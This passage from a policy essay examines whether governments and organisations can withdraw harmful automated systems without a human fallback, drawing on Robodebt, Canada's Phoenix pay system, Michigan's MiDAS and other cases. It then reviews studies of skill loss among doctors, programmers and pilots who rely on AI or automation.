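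A workforce of the old size could not have investigated 20,000 cases a week by the old method, but it did not have to, because the government was free to pursue fewer debts.

### What stopped in November 2019 and what carried on

On 19 November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began, the government announced that Services Australia would no longer raise debts based on averaged income without other evidence. Eight days later the Federal Court declared, in orders both sides had agreed to, that averaged tax data could not establish that a woman named Deanna Amato owed a debt. The scheme's history has more to do with officials' conduct than with any shortage of staff. In March 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one of them by intentionally misleading another department while the government was preparing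 the original proposal (NACC 2026).

The government could end the averaging without a substitute, because nobody had to raise those debts by hand instead. It withdrew the method of calculation but kept the online system, which was still running when Manthorpe reported in April 2021.

Staff continued to check some incomes after the halt, using other evidence to work through about 240,000 unfinished reviews. By 10 September 2020, 199,065 were left. At that rate, about 1,000 a week, the rest would have taken nearly four more years. A supporter of the argument might say the checking was failing because there weren't enough people to do it.

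A lack of capacity was only part of the reason for the slow pace. Many of the staff were busy with past debts, and for much of the period the government did not want new ones. From 3 April 2020 until November, it paused the raising and recovery of welfare debts across the country because of the pandemic. The government evidently thought this work could wait, since it suspended it for seven months for reasons unrelated to the withdrawal. The delay in billing cost public money, but it did not leave anyone without food or rent.

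The old manual procedure was also a less reliable fallback than it seems. Services Australia examined small samples of its work from before Robodebt, which may not be representative, and found that 17% of the compliance activity in 2009 and 24% in 2011 had led to debts based wholly or partly on averaging. Simply returning to the practice of 2014 would have brought back averaging, the fault that had led to the halt, on a smaller scale. Staff had to go back to gathering evidence and also stop using averaging when they couldn't get enough of it.

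### Sorting the debts by hand

Undoing the past decisions was the larger job. The government had promised to identify people whose debts rested on averaging, but the agency's records did not show which debts those were. The minister had maintained that only a "small cohort" was affected. At a Senate hearing in December 2019, reported by The Canberra Times (2019), officials said they had no idea how many people were affected and would have to check all 734,000 debts. They had assigned at least 750 staff to this, at least half of the compliance workforce.

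The reviewers looked for signs of averaging. Earnings from casual work vary, so a long run of identical fortnightly amounts suggested that someone had divided up an annual total. The agency first sorted debts by how much of the period showed identical earnings, and gave priority to those with 90% or more. Reviewers then compared each person's file with the tax data and any notes, and recorded whether the debt was based wholly, partly or not at all on averaging. They put debts in a separate category if the person appeared to have agreed to the averaged figure.

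Manthorpe found that the written guidance left much to judgement, and that the task required investigative skill and knowledge of typical income patterns. Services Australia replied that its reviewers had carried out income compliance reviews before and knew what averaged income looked like on a file. The agency's standard quality checks covered 2% of decisions by proficient staff and all decisions by novices, which gives some idea of how much that experience mattered.

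Reviewers had assessed 96% of the debts by the end of February 2020. By August the agency had identified 525,648 debts based wholly or partly on averaging. These made up about 70% of all debts raised under the program, although the minister had called them a small cohort.

If 750 people assessed 96% of roughly 750,000 debts in 15 weeks, each assessed about 64 a week, or 13 a working day. The number per person was lower if more staff joined. Either way, the reviewers can't have been establishing what each welfare recipient had actually earned. At the old rate of 20,000 full investigations a year, 750,000 would have taken more than 37 years.

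The government closed that gap with a political decision on 29 May 2020, when it announced that it would refund all repayments on debts based wholly or partly on averaging. The agency then cancelled whatever people still owed on those debts. Most refunds had gone out by November 2020. The reviewers' skill made it possible to sort the debts, but the government could finish within a year only because it chose to cancel them without first working out the correct amount for each person.

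Meanwhile, Services Australia froze a debt only after a reviewer had classed it as averaged, and kept collecting all the others. At first it didn't freeze debts in the category for people who had supposedly agreed to the figure, even though some of them may not have understood what they were agreeing to. Officials told the Senate hearing that an automated process could still seize the tax refunds of people whose debts were awaiting review. The agency said it couldn't easily freeze one type of debt for everyone at once because its software spread each repayment across everything a person owed. Manthorpe thought the agency should have paused recovery of every debt raised under the program until reviewers had checked it, since wrongly pausing a valid debt for a few months does much less harm than collecting an unlawful one.

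### Whether Australia needed the reviewers

Australia could have ended income averaging without experienced reviewers, because that took only a decision. It could also have paid people back without them by cancelling every debt raised under the program, but that would have forgiven roughly 225,000 debts that rested on payslips, bank statements or other evidence. A cruder option was to use software to cancel any debt with a long run of identical earnings, and to leave everyone else to ask for a review. This would have missed many debts that rested only partly on averaging, and people who had struggled to contest the original notice might not have asked for a review.

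The reviewers therefore affected how accurately the government could undo its decisions, and at what cost. Their work also took time that would otherwise have gone to current cases, and that time should be counted in the cost of reversal. Robodebt supports a modest version of the premise, that withdrawal is cheaper and fairer when staff who can do the work remain. It gives little support to the stronger version, that the withdrawal could not have happened without them.

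Manthorpe concluded that if Services Australia had noted on each file how it had calculated the debt, sorting the debts would have taken far less labour and done less harm to the people affected. With a reliable note, the agency could have listed the averaged debts in November 2019 by searching a database. It needed hundreds of experienced people because the system had not recorded its method, and it still had them because it had never stopped employing staff to review incomes.

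## Cases without a fallback: systems kept running and systems simply stopped

England had teachers' grades on file when it dropped its grading algorithm, and Australia still employed people who reviewed incomes when it halted Robodebt, so neither case shows what happens when nothing else can do the work. The argument's first premise is that people can take an essential function from a machine only if something else can perform it. If that is right, we would expect an organisation without a fallback to keep running a system even when it knows the system is doing harm. Canada's federal government has done this with its payroll software for ten years.

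### Canada's Phoenix pay system

In 2009 Canada set out to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 federal employees in 101 departments and agencies. Much of the work fell to about 2,000 pay advisers, who entered changes such as promotions and parental leave, answered employees' questions and corrected errors. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) describes two simultaneous projects. One would introduce Phoenix, software to automate many of the advisers' tasks in all 101 departments. The other removed the advisers from 46 departments and moved their work to a new pay centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The remaining 55 departments kept their advisers, about 800 people.

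The move to Miramichi eliminated about 1,200 adviser positions and created 550 new ones, 460 of them for advisers and the rest for support staff. These cuts were the main source of the C$70 million a year that the government expected to save, and they depended on each adviser handling many more files. Before the move, an adviser handled the files of 184 employees on average. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, expected that number to rise to 200 after the move and 400 once Phoenix was running.

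In July 2015, seven months before Phoenix launched, the department knew that advisers in Miramichi could each handle only about 150 files. Many experienced advisers had not moved there, so much of the centre's staff was new to the job. The 460 advisers could handle 69,000 files, or 75% of the 92,000 they already had on the old software. Phoenix would bring them another 92,000. At 150 files each, the full load would have needed about 1,230 advisers, roughly the number of positions the government had just cut. The executives running the project did not hire more people or lower the target.

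The software wasn't ready either. IBM, which was building it, estimated in 2012 that it would cost C$274 million, but the approved budget was C$155 million. The executives removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay, rather than ask for more money. In June 2015 they cancelled a trial with one department, and nobody tested the system as a whole before it went live.

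### No way back

Phoenix went live in 34 departments on 24 February 2016 and in the other 67 on 21 April. Less than two weeks before the first date, the department finished a contingency plan, which it never tested. The plan mostly covered a complete breakdown of the software. In all but one of its scenarios, Phoenix would keep running while staff dealt with the problem, but the plan didn't specify how they would do this or who would be responsible.

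On 11 February the consulting firm Gartner, hired by another part of the government, proposed a better plan, which was to start with a few departments whose pay was simple and run the old system in parallel in case anything went wrong. The executives did not consider this advice before the launch. Running both systems would have required staff as well as software, because someone would have had to enter each change twice. Miramichi could not keep up with even one system, though the extra work might have been manageable for a few small departments.

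Judy Foote, the minister responsible at the time of the launch, later told members of parliament that officials had told her there was "no going back", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The government had moved on to different systems and had fewer advisers. Some had lost their jobs and others had been given new ones, so "you couldn't bring them back to do it".

This kind of evidence is relevant to the first premise because it concerns what decision-makers believed they could do. It has weaknesses. Foote was repeating what officials had told her, and they may have wanted the project to go ahead. She also said that they gave her many reasons, and that she had understood Phoenix to be ready. But a record from before the launch supports part of her account. On 29 January 2016, officials warned more than 30 senior civil servants that a delay would leave the government without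 enough money or pay advisers to keep the old system running, so the cuts that Phoenix was supposed to make possible had become a reason to launch it.

The Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017) reports that outstanding pay requests at Miramichi rose from 95,600 just before the launch to 494,500 in June 2017. About half of all employees had an error in their pay of 19 April 2017, and nearly 49,000 people had been waiting more than a year for the centre to process a request. The money the government owed to some employees and had overpaid to others came to more than C$520 million in total.

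Switching Phoenix off would still have been worse for most employees, because no other system was ready to pay them. Employees can put up with an incorrect payment for a while, but few could go long without any pay.

By mid-2017, officials had hired, reassigned or planned to add close to 1,400 staff to the 550 at Miramichi, more than the 1,200 positions they had eliminated. It was therefore an exaggeration to say that the advisers couldn't be replaced, at least in number. But requests kept piling up as the new staff arrived, and advisers complained of too little training. Their job was to enter data into Phoenix and correct its errors, and hiring them did not restore the old system.

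### Other explanations for keeping Phoenix

Canada might have kept Phoenix because the old system was no longer worth going back to. *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative*, a study by Goss Gilroy Inc. for the government that drew on almost 40 interviews and eight workshops, describes the old software as failing and turnover among advisers as above average. By this account, the fallback was already deteriorating before the government cut it.

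That would make a return to the old system less attractive, but it doesn't show that one was impossible from the start. The old system paid people in 67 departments until late April 2016, so for two months the government could have halted the rollout halfway. It didn't, partly because the department took four months to recognise that it had a serious problem, and by then every department had switched. At least one agency, Statistics Canada, used its existing pay system instead of Phoenix for the temporary workers it hired for the 2016 census.

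It is also possible that the software was so poor that no number of advisers could have made up for it. Marie Lemay, the department's most senior official, didn't think so. In testimony on openparliament.ca she said that the government had left itself "absolutely no resiliency", and that she was convinced MPs would not be hearing so many complaints if it had kept the 700 staff it cut for perhaps another year. (Her figure was lower than 1,200 because she subtracted the 550 positions at Miramichi.)

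The 55 departments that kept their advisers are the best check on her claim. They also had to use Phoenix, and they had trouble too. Experienced staff are little use as a fallback if they can work only through the faulty system. The Auditor General examined seven departments, two of which did not use Miramichi, and found that all seven struggled to get accurate pay information into Phoenix on time. Phoenix could not automatically handle the shift rules for prison officers, nurses and coast guard crews. It also locked advisers out of parts of the system for about five of every ten working days while it calculated pay.

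But the staff cuts did harm of their own. Outstanding requests at Miramichi more than doubled between January 2015 and January 2016, from about 41,800 to 95,600, while everyone was still using the old software. Part of the rise came from departments transferring their files to the centre, but the auditors also blamed centralisation. A more precise comparison isn't possible because nobody had counted the outstanding requests in the 55 departments. Most likely, the government needed the old software and the advisers together, and had given up both.

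### Ten years later

Canada is slowly withdrawing Phoenix. The Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System*, an audit published in 2026, found that the project to replace it with a commercial system called Dayforce was still in its planning phase, which was due to last until June 2027. The preliminary cost estimate was more than C$4.2 billion, excluding important costs of moving departments to the new system. On 30 September 2025, the pay centre still had 233,653 overdue transactions, affecting more than 133,000 employees. About two-thirds of the transactions were over a year old. The backlog was well below its peak of 447,080, but if it is not cleared before the switch, old errors could carry over into Dayforce.

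The government had planned to finish the switch by 2034. In January 2026 it brought the date forward by about three years, partly to avoid the cost and complication of running two pay systems at once for several years. Parallel running, which Gartner had recommended in 2016, is expensive. The earlier date leaves less time to find mistakes in Dayforce while Phoenix can still be used.

Phoenix fits the first premise well because pay is an essential function, nothing else could deliver it, and the government kept the system running. This doesn't show that the government will never switch it off. Canada is taking the slow route of building a substitute while it keeps the faulty system on and pays for the errors.

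A government can manage such a crisis better than Canada did and still bear most of the cost. Queensland Health, an Australian state government department with 78,000 employees, launched a faulty payroll system in March 2010. It had a comprehensive recovery plan within four months, while Canada still lacked one after 16. The recovery still took more than 1,000 staff and contractors and over C$1.2 billion, and some issues remained eight years later.

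### What the 61 cancelled systems did

Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab, a research group, collected information on 61 systems, which gives a wider view than one case can of how often people have no fallback. Between February and September 2020, they asked experts in several countries for examples and searched news reports and official documents. They then studied 12 of the cases in more depth and interviewed 23 people.

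This method finds withdrawals that became public. It can't show what share of all government systems ends this way, and it will tend to miss systems that officials wanted to abandon but couldn't. The one clear exception is Phoenix, which the list includes by mistake, with an explanation of why it was "dropped". The government was still using Phoenix to pay federal employees during the research, and still is.

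Besides the 31 systems that had gone into use, nine ended after a pilot and three during development, while 18 were bans or moratoriums that came before any official use, most of them on facial recognition. (Some police forces covered by these bans may have tried the technology informally.)

| Field | Systems |
|---|---:|
| Policing and law | 32 |
| Welfare and benefit fraud | 12 |
| Child protection | 5 |
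| Education | 4 |
| Immigration | 3 |
| Finance | 2 |
| Border control, smart cities and health | 1 each |

Most of the systems in the largest group were additions to police work. A force that gives up software for predicting burglaries or recognising faces still has its officers, patrols and detectives, and does what it did before. An agency also loses little by switching off a tool that wasn't helping, and the most common reason for stopping, recorded in 31 cases, was officials' doubt about whether the system worked. Redden and colleagues could record several reasons for each system. They recorded protest or criticism from civil society in 26 cases, critical press coverage in 24 and legal action in 19.

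This weakens the list as evidence for either side of the dispute. Because no essential service was at risk in most of these cases, people who worry about gradual loss of control can't cite them as examples of staff stepping in to save one, and their critics can't use them to show that people are able to take essential work back from machines. The cases do show that officials can be made to give up a system.

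### Where the work went

The study's summaries often show what happened to a function after the system was gone. The following cases were chosen because their outcomes are fairly clear, so the proportion with each outcome is not meaningful.

| System | What it did | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|
| Houston schools, 2010–2016 | Scored teachers' performance | The scoring ceased |
| Santa Cruz police, 2011–2017 | Predicted crime | The predictions ceased, and the city later banned them |
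| Michigan food assistance, 2012–2015 | Disqualified people it matched to arrest warrants | People had to decide each case |
| Michigan unemployment agency, 2013–2015 | Ruled that claimants had committed fraud | People made the rulings |
| Spokane courts, from 2017 | Assessed the risk of releasing defendants before trial | Other software did it |
| Bristol council, 2014–2020 | Sorted benefit claims by risk of fraud | Other software and ordinary checks did it |
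| Denmark's EFI, 2013–2015 | Collected taxes | The government shut it down |

The Houston school district intended to use the scores to dismiss teachers, who could not examine the calculations because the supplier treated its algorithm as a trade secret. The teachers won in court on the ground that this denied them due process. The district let its contract end and did not replace the software, and lessons continued without the scores.

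Spokane's courts wanted to keep assessing defendants, but their own tool never worked as intended because of software glitches, staff turnover and trouble connecting it to state court data. After nearly three years they replaced it with a simpler program that needed less data and that courts across Kentucky, Arizona, New Jersey and Utah were already using. So a fallback can be another tool that an organisation acquires. Another tool would not have helped in Massachusetts, where a special commission advised against such tools in 2019, partly because of the risk of racial bias.

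Bristol's case suggests why some withdrawals are easy. Under the government's guidance, councils gave low-risk claims only basic checks and high-risk claims extra ones, but they checked medium-risk claims as they had always checked every claim. Staff in a council that followed this guidance never stopped using the old method. If the council dropped the software, it could treat every claim as medium-risk, which would mean more work but wouldn't require staff to learn anything new. Bristol also had new government data services for checking people's earnings and pensions, and it had fewer new claims because another benefit was replacing the one it handled.

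Denmark is the hardest case for the premise that switching off an automated system depends on people who can still do the work. Tax collection is among the most central functions of a state, and EFI, Denmark's digital system for it, took eight years to plan and develop. Two years after its launch, an official review concluded that repairing it would be extremely difficult, and the government shut it down. The public lost billions of kroner in claims that expired or went uncollected. Much of the knowledge of how the system worked lay with the contractor, Accenture, rather than with the tax authority.

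Redden and colleagues attribute the loss to the technical and legal flaws of EFI itself, so the whole of it shouldn't be blamed on switching off. Still, a treasury can collect a debt months late, and if it loses some debts altogether it can borrow or raise money elsewhere, whereas a nurse whose wages don't arrive can't wait nearly as long. That difference may explain why Denmark could shut down a bad system and Canada could not.

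### Michigan's fraud rulings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS in 2013 to process benefits. The system also checked for mismatches between what workers and employers had reported, and could issue a finding of fraud without anyone reviewing the case. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. Michigan Public (2015) reported more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average.

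The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped the automatic rulings in August 2015, and from then on only trained staff could make them, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Redden and colleagues report that pressure from the federal government and a federal lawsuit contributed to the change. The state legislature required people to make the decisions in 2017.

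Staff then reviewed 62,784 cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which people had been penalised and had not appealed. Of the 40,195 that the computer had settled alone, they reversed 85%, according to MIRS News Service. So most of the caseload that MiDAS had created was work that nobody should have done, and the staff who took over did not need to match its output. In England and Canada, by contrast, the grades and wages were still due whatever happened to the software.

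The people were not a very reliable substitute, though. In the remaining 22,589 cases, the computer had raised the suspicion and an investigator had then been involved, but the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency still reversed 44% of them. About halfway through these cases, it reported that 72% of the reversals involved averaged quarterly wages, much the same shortcut that had caused the trouble with Robodebt. In most of the reversals, the person had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat, and involving an investigator had not ensured that anyone asked about intent.

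Michigan was more careful than Australia about collecting money during the review. In January 2017 a federal judge approved an agreement that halted all collection from the people affected until staff had reviewed and confirmed each case (Associated Press, 2017). The state could afford to wait for the money. The refunds came to US$20.8 million (WKAR, *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*, 2017). In January 2024 a court approved a further US$20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (University of Michigan, 2024).

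Michigan stopped using MiDAS to rule on fraud but kept the rest of the system. In 2021 a lawyer told Bridge Michigan that he heard every day from people with problems like the earlier ones. Removing that one function was much easier than replacing the software that handled unemployment benefits, which people depended on for rent and food.

### Telling essential functions from dispensable ones

These cases differ most in what would have happened if the work had stopped. Phoenix did essential work. Work is dispensable if it can simply stop, either because it was an addition to what people did before or because people can tolerate losing it. The teacher scores in Houston and the crime predictions in Santa Cruz were dispensable.

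To classify a function before the outcome is known, it helps to ask who would go without something, what it would be, and how soon they would be hurt. Legal duties are also a guide. Canada's terms of employment, for example, normally require it to make a change in pay within about a month of a request, a standard that predates Phoenix. Whether the organisation did the work before it had the system is relevant but not decisive, because a service can begin as an extra and become one that people rely on.

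Many functions fall in between. Checking benefit claims for fraud can stop for a few weeks with little harm, but if it stopped permanently, false claims would probably grow until the scheme lost public support. Tax collection is similar on a longer timescale.

How the software is divided up also matters. Michigan could remove automatic fraud rulings and keep paying benefits, and Australia could stop averaging incomes without touching welfare payments. Canada couldn't do the same with Phoenix, because the faulty part was the pay calculation, which was also the essential part. A government that buys one large system for many purposes may be unable to switch off the harmful part without losing the part it needs.

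### A chatbot with nothing behind it

A small American case counts against another prediction of the premise, that nobody will be able to withdraw a system from an essential function without a substitute. The National Eating Disorders Association, a charity, had run a helpline for many years, with a few paid staff supervising a much larger group of volunteers. In March 2023, shortly after the staff voted to form a union, the charity told them that the helpline would close. It planned to direct people to a chatbot called Tessa. At the end of May, days before the closure, users reported that Tessa was giving them weight-loss advice, such as counting calories, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The charity took the chatbot down.

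Stopping the program was quick and required no fallback. But the charity did not reopen its helpline, so people who would have contacted it found neither a person nor a program. People in a crisis would probably consider the service essential, and the charity might have agreed a few months earlier. Someone could still argue that it was never essential, because people could try other organisations and no one knows how many came to harm.

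This loss had little to do with lost ability. The helpline's workers had not forgotten how to do their jobs in two months, and the charity could have asked them to stay. It had a fallback within reach and chose not to use it. Canada's officials faced something closer to a real constraint, though they had created it themselves. From outside the two can look alike, because in each case managers can say that the old arrangement has gone. (Some companies that replaced staff with AI have since hired people again, so a closure of this kind need not be permanent.)

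### What the first premise should say

In its original form, the first premise is wrong. It makes fallback a condition for taking a function away from a machine, but people can switch a machine off with nothing to put in its place. The eating disorders charity did so. What they can't do is switch it off and still have the work done. A better version would be:

*After an automated system is withdrawn from an essential function, the function can continue at an acceptable level only if something else can perform it before serious harm sets in.*

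This is even closer to a truism than the original, so it adds little to the argument without a separate claim about behaviour, that officials who have no substitute will keep a harmful system running because they won't accept the loss of the service. Evidence could refute that claim. Phoenix supports it, and the warning of January 2016 is the best single piece of evidence. The chatbot counts against it if one regards the helpline as essential, and Denmark's tax system counts against it to some extent. Three cases are too few to show how often officials keep such systems running, but officials are probably more reluctant to switch a system off the less time people can go without the service.

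The substitute for an automated system can be another program rather than manual work. Spokane's courts turned to one, and Canada is doing the same for its federal pay system, Phoenix. Phoenix replaced older software that pay advisers used. Federal pay followed more than 80,000 rules, and nobody suggested that advisers could apply them to 290,000 people with pen and paper. A fallback in 2016 would have consisted of the old program in working order and enough people who knew how to use it.

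## How people lose skills that a machine exercises for them

Canada's government gave up much of its ability to run payroll by cutting the jobs of the people who did it. Staff who keep their jobs can also stop being a fallback if a machine does the work for so long that they lose the skill. The argument's third premise, that heavier reliance on AI reduces fallback capacity, depends partly on how often individuals lose skills this way and how much they lose.

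Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, described how this happens in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a plant partly because they think its operators are unreliable. But they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so the operator must do the rest, watch the machine, and take over when it fails. Machines tend to fail in unusual conditions, so the operator gets the hardest cases. These take more skill than running the plant on an ordinary day, but the operator has had much less practice.

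Bainbridge thought that operators' manual skill and knowledge would both decline when a machine did the work. A practised operator adjusts a process with a few well-judged moves, while one who is out of practice overcorrects and has to correct again. People find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. She added that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. She concluded that the most reliable machines may need the most investment in training, because their operators get so little practice on the job.

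This argument was a prediction, and it is stronger the less often people still do the work. It applies less to councils like Bristol's, where the software left staff some claims to check the old way.

### Decay, failure to learn and reduced effort

People may be less able to take over from a machine because their skills have decayed through lack of practice. Or they may never have acquired the skills, because the machine did the work while they were supposed to be learning.

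Reduced effort is different from lost skill. A doctor who knows that software will also check a scan may look at it less carefully and miss something, despite still having the skill to read it correctly. This can do serious harm while the system runs, but it should end once doctors know that nothing else is checking the scans.

People may also be unwilling to work without a machine. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that more software developers were declining to join a study of AI's effect on productivity because they didn't want to work without AI, although it had also cut the study's pay from US$150 to US$50 an hour. Their reluctance doesn't show that they had forgotten how to program, but an employer that took the tools away might lose some of its developers.

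The word "deskilling" can obscure these differences. Crowston and Bolici's *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* uses it for work that comes to require less skill. One example is a study of 5,179 customer service agents, in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of novice and low-skilled agents by 34% and did little for the most skilled. An employer with such a tool may be able to hire less skilled people, but the result doesn't show that any agent lost an ability. Testing for that would require comparing the agents' unaided work with their own earlier results or with the work of similar people who had never used the assistant.

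### Colonoscopy with and without AI

In a US survey that Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills. Few studies have tested whether this happens. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of it in only one study, from Poland.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. The doctors search for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a standard measure of their performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the AI was on for some days and off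 for others. The researchers could therefore compare examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

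The study did not randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, counting those with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Different patients or busier doctors could both have lowered the detection rate, and the study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The fall was steepest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, so part of it might be a return to normal after a few unusually good months. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible, in a comment quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

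The examinations with AI are another reason for doubt. In the same three months, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found before AI was introduced, though this difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had already weakened the skills of doctors in the comparison group. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, that would explain why the rates were low both with and without AI.

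Even if AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely explanation. The doctors performed more than 80% as many unaided examinations in the second period as in the first, and people with decades of experience don't usually forget how to do something in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on. Doctors might keep waiting for the machine's marker out of habit on days when the machine is off. They would then be a worse fallback at first, but they could probably break the habit faster than they could rebuild a lost skill.

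In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors had shifted their attention to other things, such as exposing more of the bowel lining. They consider this shift harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. The Polish researchers replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, and called for trials to establish whether the effect was real.

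A Norwegian trial soon came closer to testing what happens when AI is withdrawn. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. (Mori had also worked on the Polish study.) They counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

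| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Polish decline may therefore be temporary.

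The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, and some of the inexperienced doctors performed about two dozen examinations or fewer in the last phase. But a larger observational study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), points the same way. It compared 4,712 matched colonoscopies over three years at a centre with AI in half its rooms and found no decline in unaided detection. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived improved even when working without it. They might have improved anyway over three years, which could hide a loss. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also notes that the research team included developers of the AI.

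Together, these studies give little reason to think that doctors lose the ability to find growths after a few months of using AI for some of their patients. None of the studies followed doctors who had used AI for every patient for ten years, or included beginners who had learned with it from their first examination. Even the inexperienced Norwegian doctors had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies.

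### Programmers who learn with AI

Evidence that people fail to acquire skills is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign learners to work with or without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks with Trio. Half had access to a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just used.

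The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz than those who had not, about three-quarters of a standard deviation. They were not significantly faster, partly because some spent many minutes writing questions for the assistant. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone.

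How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four programmers who had it write all their code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and scored 86%. The groups were tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the better scorers may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

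The experiment lasted about an hour, and the quiz followed immediately. The quiz also did not require people to write code, which anyone replacing the machine would have to do. But a later experiment, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), retested students after 48 hours. Those with AI scored higher on the programming assignment (89% versus 69%) but lower on a quiz about its content, both immediately afterwards (41% versus 53%) and in the retest (39% versus 52%). Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the students with AI had learned less in the first place.

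In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with simulated AI help available on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last round, and people asked more often when help cost less. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined studies of programming and found significant learning gains only where students could still use AI during the test.

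By contrast, some of the experiments in a wider review, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), found no harm or even a benefit. In one, 95 undergraduates studied construction engineering from lecture slides. Some had only the slides, some could also use an AI assistant freely, and some had the assistant and a structured method for questioning it. On a test without AI, the students with the structured method scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those with only slides, while free use of the assistant made almost no difference. In another experiment, 69 schoolchildren learned Python, some of them with AI. Those with AI did far better during the lessons and about the same as the others on a test without it.

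AI doesn't always prevent learning. The risk is greatest when people let it do the part of the task they would have learned from, and newer tools make that easier. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents that write code on their own, because users don't even have to think of questions to ask. Nobody has yet measured the effect across a profession. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that experiments can test what people can do without AI but include few people, while companies' usage records cover many people but don't show what they have learned.

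### Which skills fade, and how fast

The Polish doctors never stopped practising, and the programmers were learning something new, but older research covers people who learned a skill and then did not use it. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. Immediately after training, people had lost almost no skill. After more than a year without use, average performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations, so a typical person did worse than about 92% of people had done at the end of training.

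People retained physical tasks and tasks performed for speed better than mental tasks and tasks that call for accuracy. Deciding a benefit claim or checking a payslip is mental work that has to be accurate, so those skills are likely to fade faster. The average may overstate the loss for a caseworker with 20 years' experience, though, because people generally retain more of a skill if they kept practising it long after they first mastered it.

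Airline pilots, who have worked with automation for decades, show a similar difference between manual and mental skills. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

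Skill at flying by hand can fade too. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach manually. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, followed the correct path less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. The two studies are compatible, since a pilot may still be able to fly by hand but do it less precisely.

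Pilots are probably better placed than most workers to keep their skills, because regulators require them to keep practising. They also watch what the automation does, and Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who actively follow a flight retain more of the mental skills. An office worker whose software decides cases overnight has less chance to follow the work.

### Obsolete skills, AI as a teacher, and relearning

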